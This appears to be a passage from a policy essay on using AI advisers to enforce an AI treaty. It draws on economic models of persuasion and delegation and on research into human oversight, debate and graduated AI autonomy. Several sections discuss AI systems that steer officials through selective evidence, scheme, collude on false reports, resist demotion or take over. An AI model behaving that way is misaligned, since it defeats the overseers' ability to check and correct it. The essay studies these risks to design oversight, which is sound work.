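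Aghion and Tirole point out an important limit, though. In their basic model, the principal accepts everything because any serious proposal is at least as good as doing nothing. An attack on an innocent party is plainly worse than doing nothing. If some options are harmful, and the agent has evidence the principal can verify, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled those options out.

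The officials deciding about the mine could refuse to shut down the gas plant until they had proof that no hospital depended on it. They might still know too little to choose the best response, but they could avoid one of the worst. This works when officials can check the evidence themselves, as they could with a map of the local grid, but not when they have only a bare estimate that training will finish in six days.

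Real authority is also hard to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates can mislead, because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, people don't propose things they expect their boss to reject. A committee that never objects might therefore be very powerful, because its adviser has learned to suggest only what the members want. Kokotajlo's test of whose mind an outsider should study would still correctly identify the committee.

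### An adviser that never lies

In that model, each party learns either everything or nothing. But an adviser might also choose how much to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much power this choice can give the adviser, using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants justice. The same numerical example applies to an AI adviser and an enforcement body.

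Out of every 100 suspects, 30 are violating the treaty, and both the adviser and the body know this. The body thinks attacking an innocent suspect is exactly as bad as sparing a violator, so it acts whenever the chance of guilt is 50% or more. The adviser favours action in every case. It chooses the test, but it can't fake or hide the results, and the body knows exactly how the test works.

Without a test, the body never acts, because 30% is below its threshold, so it is right about the 70 innocent suspects and wrong about the 30 violators. With a perfect test, it would act against only the 30 violators and always be right.

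The adviser can get more enforcement from a less accurate test. It picks one that flags every violator and 30 of the 70 innocent suspects. Half of the 60 flagged suspects are guilty, and a 50% chance of guilt is just enough for the body to act, so it acts in all 60 cases.

| Test (per 100 suspects) | Actions taken | Violators stopped | Innocent suspects attacked | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
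| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The adviser's choice | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The body is right 70% of the time, as often as with no adviser. A perfect test would have given it 30 more right decisions. With the adviser's test, the body stops 30 more violators but also attacks 30 innocent suspects. By the body's own standards, these cancel out, so the adviser gets the whole benefit of the information. The adviser can't get the body to attack more often, because if the test flagged a 31st innocent suspect, a flagged suspect would probably be innocent, and the body would stop acting on flags.

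(The example assumes that the body acts when it is exactly balanced between the two choices. If it might not, the adviser can choose a test that flags 29 innocent suspects, which leaves the body just one right decision better off.)

Some obvious audits of this adviser would find nothing wrong. It never misses a violator, so everyone it clears is innocent. Its probabilities are also accurate, since exactly half of the suspects it rates at 50% are guilty. Requiring an AI's makers to prove that its estimates come true at the stated rate wouldn't help here, though it is a good idea.

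The body's record of following advice can't show whether the adviser is steering it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser trying to influence a decision never needs anything more complicated than a test that recommends an action, which the other party then always follows. A body with a perfect test would also follow every recommendation. To tell whether the test was perfect or designed to steer the body, somebody would have to find out how many of the suspects it had attacked were innocent.

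An adviser that opposed enforcement would have an even easier task. The body does nothing by default, so the adviser could prevent enforcement by choosing a test that revealed nothing.

Still, the example doesn't quite support the claim that whoever supplies the information decides. The adviser wanted action against all 100 suspects and got it against 60. If only 10 of the 100 had been guilty, it could have got action against at most 20. The body's right to refuse also protects it, since by its own standards it does no worse than it would have done alone. But that protection is worth little if the body would do badly alone. In this example, never acting is the right decision 70% of the time, but it would let every covert superintelligence project finish.

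### What a plan could change

In the example, a single adviser with its own aim chooses the test, and there is no outside evidence. The example also assumes that the adviser reports truthfully, which may seem its least realistic part, since an AI might lie.

Dropping that assumption would tend to weaken the adviser. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser bound to report truthfully does at least as well as it would under any other rules of communication. If the body knew that the adviser could flag anyone it liked and always wanted action, the flags would mean nothing, and the body would go back to never acting. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) finds that giving the sender a greater chance to influence a report can benefit the recipient and can make the sender's payoff drop suddenly. This protects the officials only if they know that the report might be false. If they were wrongly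 convinced that the AI was honest, lying would work very well.

Such an adviser may also be believed fairly easily. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) study when an adviser could benefit from tampering with its messages while sending the same number of each type. An adviser that wants action regardless of the facts can't benefit, because it gains nothing by clearing a guilty suspect and flagging an innocent one instead. To believe it, the body only has to know that the normal rate is 60 flags per 100 suspects.

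A reputation for accuracy can also replace a binding promise. *Persuasion for the long run* finds that when the public record contains only coarse summary statistics, an adviser can keep up this kind of persuasion without losing any of its gains. When all the feedback is public, persuasion often requires punishments along the way that reduce those gains. A plan that judged its AI by a single accuracy score could therefore leave the adviser's whole advantage in place. Publishing the outcome of each case might reduce that advantage, but secrecy would make publication difficult.

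An adviser that shared the body's aim would choose the perfect test, and the problem would disappear. Bringing their aims only closer together is less reliable, since Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer preferences can reduce how much information passes between two parties. The adviser's aim can also differ from the body's without being sinister. A monitoring system trained with large rewards for catching violators and small penalties for false alarms might well come to favour action.

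The aim might also come from the company that made the system. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested language models on 20 business decisions with two options each, and had them rank the interests of different groups. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after it was trained in values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The training also changed which groups the model favoured, rather than making it neutral. Park argues that better prompts can't solve this, because customers can't alter what the vendor has trained in.

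Park's results are evidence that advice from real systems can reflect priorities the person in charge never chose. The results come from business dilemmas, which are very different from military strikes, and a government might be glad to have an adviser that kept refusing to help with an atrocity. A government that trained its own model could choose the model's priorities, but it would still have to find out whether the training had worked.

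If the body could insist on a perfect test, it would always be right, whatever the adviser wanted. Knowing the error rate isn't enough. The body in the example knows that the test flags three sevenths of the innocent, and acts anyway because it has nothing better. It needs to be able to demand a better test before acting, and someone on its side has to know that one is possible. That would be hard in the case of the mine, where an AI may have invented the detector.

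The body could instead commit to a higher standard of proof, announcing that it would act only when the chance of guilt was at least 90%, even though it would prefer to act at 50%. The adviser's test could then flag only 3 innocent suspects along with the 30 violators, and the body would be right 97 times out of 100. It would gain nearly the whole benefit of the information by promising to turn down cases it would otherwise accept.

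That promise would be hard to keep. Officials who thought a forbidden model was 60% likely to be finished within six days would be very tempted to make an exception. If the adviser expected them to give in, it could go back to the worse test. A law that forbade exceptions would help, as long as the officials believed they had to obey it in an emergency.

Suppose human inspectors can find outside evidence that proves the innocence of half of all innocent suspects, and never clear a guilty one. If the adviser doesn't expect the inspections, its test still flags 30 innocent suspects, and the inspectors clear 15 of them. The body is now right 85% of the time.

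If the adviser expects the inspections, it can choose a test that flags 60 innocent suspects instead of 30. The inspectors clear 30 of them, and the body again acts against 30 violators and 30 innocent suspects. It is again right 70% of the time, but has also paid for the inspections. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a similar effect, in which cheaper verification makes the sender's best public signal less informative.

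With these numbers, if the adviser expects inspections, they make no difference until they can clear more than four sevenths of innocent suspects, about 57%. Above that, the inspectors' findings alone are strong enough to justify action. If inspections cleared 90% of innocent suspects, the body would attack only 7 of them and be right 93% of the time, but it could do just as well by relying on the inspectors without the adviser.

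A weaker check can still help if the adviser doesn't see it coming. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of an unexpected witness, whose evidence a prosecutor would have to disclose even if it hurt the case. For a treaty, this is an argument for surprise inspections by methods the AI doesn't know about, and against letting the AI plan the inspections, which would otherwise be a natural job for it.

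If the person in command relies on a single AI adviser, a second one with different aims might reveal what the first left out. But that person might not be able to tell which to trust. Weber described this problem in Russia, where rival ministries bombarded one another with long memoranda and the tsar couldn't judge between them.

The example also assumes that the body knows the true share of violators. In an advice-only plan, the 30% figure might come from the AI's research. If the body wrongly believed that 60% of suspects were guilty, it would act against all 100 without asking for any test, and it would be right only 30% of the time. Its right to refuse would no longer protect it, because it would be relying on a false figure to decide when to refuse. To avoid this, people could choose some suspects at random and investigate them without AI. This would catch violators slowly, but it would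 give the body its own estimate of how common they were.

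## The case for letting AI enforce, at once or later

If officials are going to follow an AI's advice anyway, asking for their approval may add only delay. Some researchers therefore think AI systems should eventually enforce agreements themselves. A few would accept this even before anyone could be sure the systems were safe, if the alternative looked worse.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

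In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo expects the people in charge of powerful AI to make two opposite mistakes. He expects them to hand over trust while the risks still outweigh the benefits, for example by letting systems that may be misaligned run their own data centres and improve themselves. He then expects them to keep a person approving decisions long after that person mostly gets in the way. Between those two points, AI systems could take over the world if they tried, but nobody would let them deal with problems they could solve much better than people can.

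An advice-only plan could end up in that position. People would run much of the risk of relying on AI but lose part of the benefit because human approval is slow. Kokotajlo isn't confident that this would be a mistake, because an honest AI, like the charity's honest chief executive, might still have goals that people don't share. He thinks that ideally people would never make either handoff, make both together once they had very good evidence, or hand over decisions while AI systems watched each other so closely that none could take over.

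Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, would accept more risk. He wrote in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that it may well be right to give up control even if there is a serious chance the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that if developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time, deferring fully to AI is probably their best strategy, though getting more time would be much better. Another commenter replied to Greenblatt that people shouldn't treat a handover to untrustworthy AI as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

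The case for an early handover therefore depends on whether AI enforcement is less likely than human enforcement to end in catastrophe. If the chance were 30% with humans and 20% with AI, handing over would be the better choice. But both figures would be guesses, and officials might have to get them from the AI.

Another commenter argued that people can't go on handling ever more destructive weapons responsibly. If each year carried a 0.5% chance of a war or engineered pandemic that ended civilisation, the chance over 300 years would be about 78%. That supports replacing human command at some point, but gives little reason to do it this decade.

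### An enforcer that keeps its word

A body that promised to act only on 90% certainty would be tempted to break its promise in an emergency, but an AI built to keep the promise might not be. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about treaties. The United States and China might both want to respect each other's sovereignty forever, because otherwise they would be stuck in a race for robot armies, weapons of mass destruction and AI that can persuade anyone of anything. Neither can trust the other's leaders to keep their word, but both might trust an AI that they had designed and trained to keep it.

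In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such an arrangement could last for at least millions of years. Digital systems can store exact copies of their goals and correct errors in them, so an institution run by AI needn't drift as human institutions do. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* also lists AI-enforced institutions among the developments that could have extremely persistent effects, though its author isn't very confident that they will happen.

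Kokotajlo values this permanence because it removes the reason to race, but it would preserve a bad treaty just as effectively. The drafters can't foresee every case, and as Park notes in a discussion of contracts, control then depends on who decides the cases the text leaves open. Under an AI treaty keeper, the AI would decide them. The governments could keep a right to amend the treaty by unanimous agreement, which would let them correct mistakes. But they could also use that right to abandon the treaty, harming any country that had relied on it without having a vote.

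Each side would also need to know that the AI wasn't secretly loyal to the other. An August 2026 post about handing civilisation's decisions to AI suggests that AIs might be more trusted partners than people, because others could inspect their source code. A commenter objected that this old idea fits modern systems badly. Developers produce these systems through training, and nobody can yet read a system's intentions from its weights. Two governments could still inspect the training process together, but they would be relying on their tests of the finished system.

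### What the AI would need to be like

Greenblatt lists three conditions for a full handover of decisions to go well. The AIs must be wise and competent even on open-ended questions whose answers are extremely hard to check. They must actually be trying to do what people want on those questions. And they must not seek power for their own ends, or at least not much.

Discussions of AI takeover concentrate on the third condition, but Greenblatt thinks the first two could be bigger obstacles in practice. At the mine, an AI might detect forbidden training very accurately and still be bad at judging whether an attack would make other members leave the treaty. That judgement would be hard to check even afterwards, because nobody would see what would have happened otherwise. A system might also learn to write strategic advice that impressed its readers without using its full ability to get the strategy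 right.

A Redwood Research post describes the hope that the first AIs wouldn't need to be perfect. If they were good enough, they would make their successors wiser and better aligned, and those would do the same for the next generation. Throughout, some group of people would still be able to correct the AIs and would keep the long-term decisions about values. The author is fairly confident that something like this can work but unsure how hard it is to start. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats, the author puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks at over 90%. That estimate assumes people have already made sure the first AIs aren't schemers, which is a large part of the problem.

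The August 2026 post describes AIs with more limited aims. They would end the period of acute risk, prevent coups and protect people's ability to deliberate, while staying at roughly human intelligence and avoiding explosive growth. According to the post, development might slow down within weeks of the handover, because AIs with human values would find the pace frightening and could negotiate a slowdown better than people can. The AIs would still ask people for help with philosophy, forecasting and questions of value, but they would make the decisions themselves, which reverses the roles in the advice-only plan.

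The AIs might then hand power back because they had concluded that the handover was a mistake, had finished their limited task, or had found that they couldn't go further without becoming too capable to trust. Even misaligned AIs might do so if they were honest enough to recognise the problem. The post considers a handback likely enough that people should keep their own decision-making institutions. A commenter added that those institutions could lose their skills without anyone noticing.

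A voluntary handback does not protect against an AI that wants power, because that AI would not choose to give it up. A trustworthy AI might hand power back, but the possibility of a handback is a poor reason to trust an AI.

### What officials lose by deciding for themselves

Economists have found a reason besides speed to let an adviser make decisions. If its goals differ slightly from its audience's, it can't tell them everything it knows and be believed, so some of its knowledge goes unused. If they let it decide, it uses everything it knows, though partly for its own purposes.

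The standard example can describe enforcement. Suppose the right response to a violation is a number between 0 (do nothing) and 1 (destroy the site), and officials think each number is equally likely to be right. Their loss is the square of the distance between the response they choose and the right one. The AI knows the right response but always prefers one 0.1 stronger, and the officials know about this bias.

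Without advice, the officials' best choice is 0.5, and their expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If they let the AI decide, every response is too strong by 0.1, so the loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.010.

Advice is worse than letting the AI decide, because the officials can't rely on exact reports. If they believed them, the AI would report 0.5 whenever the right response was 0.4, and get what it wanted. Knowing this, the officials would subtract 0.1, so the AI would add 0.2, and so on.

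A vague report can be credible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased adviser will in effect reveal only which interval the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1, the AI can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the officials respond with the midpoint of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is 0.2, the AI wants a response of 0.3. Saying "above" would get it 0.65, which is far too strong even for the AI, so it honestly says "below". If the truth is exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between them. The officials' expected loss is about 0.031, three times what it would be if they let the AI decide.

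Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that this result holds more generally. Someone who knows less than their adviser does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest between them is small compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto is usually worse than handing over the decision completely, unless the conflict is extreme.

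That finding seems to contradict the arithmetic in favour of a human veto because this kind of model leaves out mistakes. The adviser knows the truth but has slightly different preferences from the decision-maker, so a veto has no errors to catch. A real monitoring system would be both biased and sometimes mistaken. A veto that did harm by blocking its slightly biased decisions might still be worth keeping to stop the badly mistaken ones.

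Deferential officials also do surprisingly well in the model. Ottaviani (2000) points out in *The Economics of Advice* that officials who do whatever the adviser recommends have in effect delegated the decision. They therefore lose only 0.010, while careful sceptics lose 0.031. But if the AI can't tell which kind of official will read its report, and thinks half of them are sceptics, it exaggerates by 0.2 instead of 0.1. The sceptics know this and work out the truth exactly, but the deferential officials now lose 0.040.

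### When handing over the decision backfires

A larger bias reverses the result. At a bias of 0.3, letting the AI decide leads to a loss of 0.090, compared with 0.083 if officials ignore it. Asking the AI for advice doesn't help either, because its advice conveys no information once the bias reaches 0.25.

Some arrangements can improve on both pure advice and full delegation. In one that Ottaviani describes, the adviser decides but may not go above a fixed limit. The best limit is 1 minus the bias, so with a bias of 0.3, the AI could choose any response up to 0.7. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013), the person in charge keeps the decision but rules out some options before hearing the advice. The table gives the officials' expected loss under each arrangement. For the version with fewer options, they allow only the responses 0.3 and 0.7.

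| Arrangement | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.2 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Advice only | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Advice, with two options left | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| AI decides | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| AI decides, up to a limit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

Ruling out options helps because it gives the AI less to gain by exaggerating. With a bias of 0.1, for example, the AI now says "below" whenever the truth is under 0.4, since a response of 0.3 is closer to the one it prefers than 0.15 was. At the two larger biases, people who keep the decision but rule out options in this way do better than people who hand it to the AI without limits. But they have to stick to the remaining options. An official who hears "below" would then prefer a response of 0.2, and if the AI expects the official to choose it, the advantage disappears.

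Limiting the AI's powers works even better in all three columns, but officials have to know the AI's bias to set the best limit. That may be the hardest part to apply to AI. Economists can write the bias into an economic model, but developers would have to discover it by testing, and it might depend on whether a data centre is in an ally's territory or a rival's.

The case for delegation also depends on the type of decision. If the officials at the mine can only shut the gas plant or leave it running, the AI needs to say only "shut it" or "don't". If they would follow that advice, they get the same result as if the AI had decided, and if they wouldn't, they are better off having kept the decision. In this model, delegation beats advice only when the response has to be finely adjusted, such as in choosing how much power to cut and for how long, while the most drastic uses of force are often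 closer to yes-or-no decisions.

Whether an adviser has to convince anyone may also affect what it learns. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied experts who choose what to investigate. An expert who can act alone learns what serves their own purposes, but one who has to persuade somebody else may do better to gather information that is equally useful to both, because the other person discounts anything else. In those cases, taking the expert's advice works better than delegating the decision. An AI that cared only about stopping forbidden training might never look for the hospital that depends on the gas plant, but it would have a reason to look if it had to convince officials who cared about hospitals.

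Even a very biased adviser can sometimes make honest comparisons. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives the example of a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one the customer buys. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI biased toward more inspections, but not toward any particular site, could likewise be believed about which of two sites was more suspicious. Wolitzky also shows that two advisers who both know the truth can sometimes be made to reveal all of it if any disagreement between them leads to a result both dislike, but this method would fail if two AIs coordinated on the same false report.

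### Trusting an AI with every decision

Crawford and Sobel's adviser has a known bias and makes one kind of decision. An AI in charge of enforcement would face many kinds, including some nobody had thought of. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines what a person would have to believe about an AI to be willing to let it make any decision at all.

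If a person and an AI want the same things, leaving every decision to the AI requires "total trust". This means that, for any quantity and any amount, if the person learns that the AI expects the quantity to be at least that amount, the person must expect that too. For example, if officials learned that the AI expected at least 1,000 deaths from leaving the mine alone, they would have to expect at least 1,000 themselves. If they thought that the AI tended to overestimate how fast covert projects advance, there would be some decision they shouldn't leave to it.

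If the AI's values may also differ from the officials', the requirement is even stricter. Once the officials knew the AI's beliefs and values, they could never prefer one action to another unless the AI did too. It is hard to imagine a government honestly holding that view of any adviser, human or artificial.

Better information doesn't always make up for different values, as one of the paper's examples shows. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Alice can open it and take the contents, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides alone, she should open it, and her expected gain is 2. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but he values every amount either 4 too high or 3 too low, and Alice doesn't know which. If she lets Bob decide, her expected gain is only about 1.92. If he simply told her which amount he had ruled out, she would leave the box closed when he had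 ruled out 8, and her expected gain would be about 2.33. In this example, the best arrangement is for Bob to advise honestly and Alice to decide.

But people can trust an AI with some decisions without trusting it with all of them. Herrmann and colleagues show that it can be rational to delegate a particular kind of decision even to a quite misaligned agent, if it is accurate enough. Another reason to delegate is that the agent might have better options, which they call greater "reach". In another of their examples, Alice can choose among three boxes, while Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two others, both of them good. The average gain per box rises from about 0.67 to 1.9 if Bob decides. An AI enforcer might likewise find a way to pause only the chips that were training the forbidden model, so nobody would have to shut down a power plant. But greater reach could also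 give it much worse options, such as manipulating the host government.

So the two bodies of theory are compatible. Dessein gives a reason to let the AI make some decisions, where its aims are close to people's and its knowledge is much better than theirs. The universal result is a reason not to conclude from success with those decisions that the AI should make the rest.

### Granting force one power at a time

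Software developers have begun to work out how to delegate gradually. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI systems that write code. At the lowest, the system suggests code and a person makes every change. At the highest, it releases software by itself while people set policy and review its records. A system must meet a standard of evidence for each level, and it loses that level automatically if its performance declines, for instance after an upgrade.

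*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) treats each skill separately, so being good at one task wouldn't give a system authority over another. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, but demotion happens without waiting for approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that current evidence and conditions, not just past success, must keep justifying the authority, especially if the system goes on learning while in use.

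For an AI treaty, the stages might look like this.

| Power | What people should see first |
|---|---|
| Recommending action | Its error rates at sites where inspectors found out the truth independently, including sites it had cleared |
| Brief, reversible measures below a fixed limit, such as pausing chips in a declared data centre for an hour | Better decisions than officials make in similar cases, and a reliable way for people to undo them |
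| Cutting power to a site against its owner's will | A small and known bias, good judgement about side effects, and refusal of unlawful orders from any government |
| Destroying a site | Greenblatt's three conditions, tested in cases that the AI couldn't tell from real ones, and good evidence that waiting for people would do more harm |
| Interpreting the treaty or designing its own successor | Something close to the agreement on beliefs and values that universal delegation requires |

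The evidence gets scarcer further down the table. A coding system can complete thousands of tasks in a week, and its owners can reverse most of its mistakes. An enforcer would have to handle about 300 cases without an error before people could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%, and there may never be 300 hidden data centres. Simulated cases could fill the gap only if the AI couldn't recognise them. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes earlier work in which an AI with imperfect memory faces enough tests that a misaligned one either slips up or behaves well to avoid detection. The paper's own approach is to limit the AI's information and discretion, so that even an AI that wanted to cause harm could do only a limited amount. Until the tests are much better, such limits seem the safer basis for granting the middle powers in the table.

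Automatic demotion would also need changes before it could work for enforcement. A violator that could make the AI look unreliable, perhaps by staging a few false alarms, could get it switched off just before starting a forbidden project. People would have to be ready to take over immediately, and they would need a way to disarm an AI that resisted demotion. The owner of a coding system can cancel its permissions, but if an AI commands all the forces that could make it give up power, people can't take that power back without its cooperation.

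## Can people check what AI advisers tell them?

A human veto adds the most when officials reject bad advice more often than good advice. Human command is then a safeguard, at least against mistakes. If officials can't tell bad advice from good, the argument for human command has to depend on something else, such as the number of people who must carry out an order. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people use advice from machines, but few of the participants were officials, and most of the bad advice was mistaken rather than deliberately misleading.

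### When the adviser is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as under an advice-only plan. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

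In one team's experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People judged the reviews correctly only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept everything it recommended. People identified the birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

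Officials who know much less than their AI adviser are in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. Their position seems to favour letting AI decide, but a human veto that lowers accuracy can still be worth having if wrongful attacks are worse than missed violations.

A review is either real or fake, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets a right one. For accuracy to be 69% instead of 73%, people must have rejected 4 more right answers than wrong ones in every 100. For example, they might have rejected 10 of the 27 wrong answers and 14 of the 73 right ones. If those had all been recommendations to use force, the veto would have prevented 10 wrongful attacks and left 14 violations unanswered. The veto would have been worth having if a wrongful attack was more than 1.4 times as harmful as an unanswered violation.

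Better AI hasn't removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone.

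The newer study also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, since the experiments differed in other ways too, but it suggests a way to divide the work between officials and AI. Officials could decide whether stopping a forbidden model justifies cutting off a hospital, while the AI works out whether the hospital would lose power. Officials would probably add less by second-guessing the AI's reading of a power signal.

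Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the earlier study, but in the newer one they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This is encouraging for officials with an honest adviser, but it is weak evidence about an adviser that tries to mislead them, because a good explanation can also make a false claim more convincing.

*AutoAnalysis* is a small example of people relying on AI for facts. AI agents searched 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, had an agent from a different family of models check another sample, and warned that models from different families may still make similar errors. Readers can check a number against the original paper, but officials can't as easily check what an AI tells them about the inside of a mine.

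### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to enforcement. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft, whose markings were partly or fully hidden. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

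People changed their answer 23% of the time. Advice that is right half the time will contradict anyone about half the time, so they probably followed it in a little under half of the disagreements. They had little basis for choosing when to follow it. In five practice rounds without time pressure, the average participant had got only 2.65 right, and guessing would average 2.5.

Some participants read that the AI had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way. The first description made people just under two percentage points more likely to follow the AI's advice, although the advice was no better. Officials would also receive assurances about their AI and would need to know what the tests had shown.

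People who knew a little about AI changed their answers most often, about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and miss what it doesn't flag, among people with just enough knowledge to be overconfident. But these rates combine good and bad advice, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. The share of changes that were correct is more useful evidence, and among participants who had done badly in practice, it rose with knowledge of AI from about 50% to nearly 70%. Teaching officials about AI could therefore help, though the study's task of identifying aircraft is much easier than judging whether a training run will finish in six days.

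Governments often require human oversight without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies can do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting blame onto the people who operate them. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. For a treaty body, that would mean testing officials on false reports before they handle real ones.

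In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) makes a similar point about armed forces. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from a carrier by catapult, its pilots keep their hands off the control stick, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. Kahn thinks armed forces could become better than companies at managing such risks, since they control their users' training and test their equipment extensively. But a treaty body would have far fewer hidden data centres to learn from than the Navy has had launches.

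### Letting two AIs argue

People who can't check a claim may still be able to tell which of two arguments about it is better. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models with access to a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between the answers. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped more in defending a true answer than a false one.

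Debate can also work better than relying on one untrustworthy adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human experts as the debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, with weaker language models as the judges. Debate again beat a single consultant. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and gave mixed results on other tasks, such as mathematics. Debate might suit officials because they would usually have less information than their advisers, but it might help them less if they already had firm opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment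 of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that debates helped people judge claims about COVID-19, but helped those with sceptical beliefs less.

Khan's judges could rely on the marked quotations. In the mine case, the debaters would quote meter readings and satellite images, and somebody would have to confirm that these were genuine without relying on either AI. Otherwise the debater that was better at inventing evidence might win.

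Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano also pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can hide an error in such a long argument that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. The prediction that training will finish in six days could depend on hundreds of assumptions about chips, algorithms and the size of the model. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a form of debate that lets the honest side win without needing far more computing power than its opponent. Their proof requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in estimating its steps don't change the conclusion. A forecast with hundreds of uncertain inputs may not be stable.

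### When rival advisers reveal the truth

Economists have worked out conditions under which competing advisers reveal everything a decision-maker needs. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts study advisers that can leave out evidence but can't fake it. A shrewd decision-maker might need only one such adviser. If an AI always wants to shut the gas plant and presents no proof that the chips are training a forbidden model, officials can assume it has none. But they need to know what the AI wants and what evidence it would have if the chips were training such a model.

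Officials who don't know this can rely on competition between advisers instead. This works if, whenever officials are about to make the wrong decision, some adviser prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it. If one AI wants to shut the plant and another wants to leave it running, the second has a reason to mention the hospital. Competition fails if neither AI knows about the hospital, if both want the plant shut, or if officials can't verify the proof.

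In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Marco Battaglini found a way to get honest advice without proof, provided the decision has more than one part. Suppose officials must decide how much of the mine's power to cut and for how many days. One adviser always wants to cut too much but agrees with the officials about how long. The other wants the cut to last too long but agrees about how much. Officials can ask the first adviser only about the number of days and the second only about the amount. Neither gains by lying, because each influences only the part on which it agrees with the officials.

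Advisers' biases are rarely so convenient, but Battaglini shows that officials can find similar questions for almost any two advisers whose biases point in different directions, even if the biases are large. The method fails if both advisers want cuts that are too big and too long in the same proportion. Two copies of one model might well have such biases, and so might two models from different companies if both were trained with large rewards for catching violators. The method also requires both advisers to know the truth and the officials to know each adviser's bias.

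### What a second alarm adds

Two advisers can agree on something false even when neither is trying to mislead anyone. Suppose one site in 1,000 is cheating on the treaty, and an AI monitor raises the alarm at 99% of cheating sites and 1% of honest ones. When the alarm goes off, the chance that the site is cheating is only about 9%, though an official might think it is 99%.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 sites, of which 100 are cheating. It flags 99 of the cheating sites, along with 1% of the 99,900 honest sites, or 999. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged sites is cheating. A second monitor with the same accuracy can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes.

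| Evidence against a site | Cheating sites | Honest sites | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
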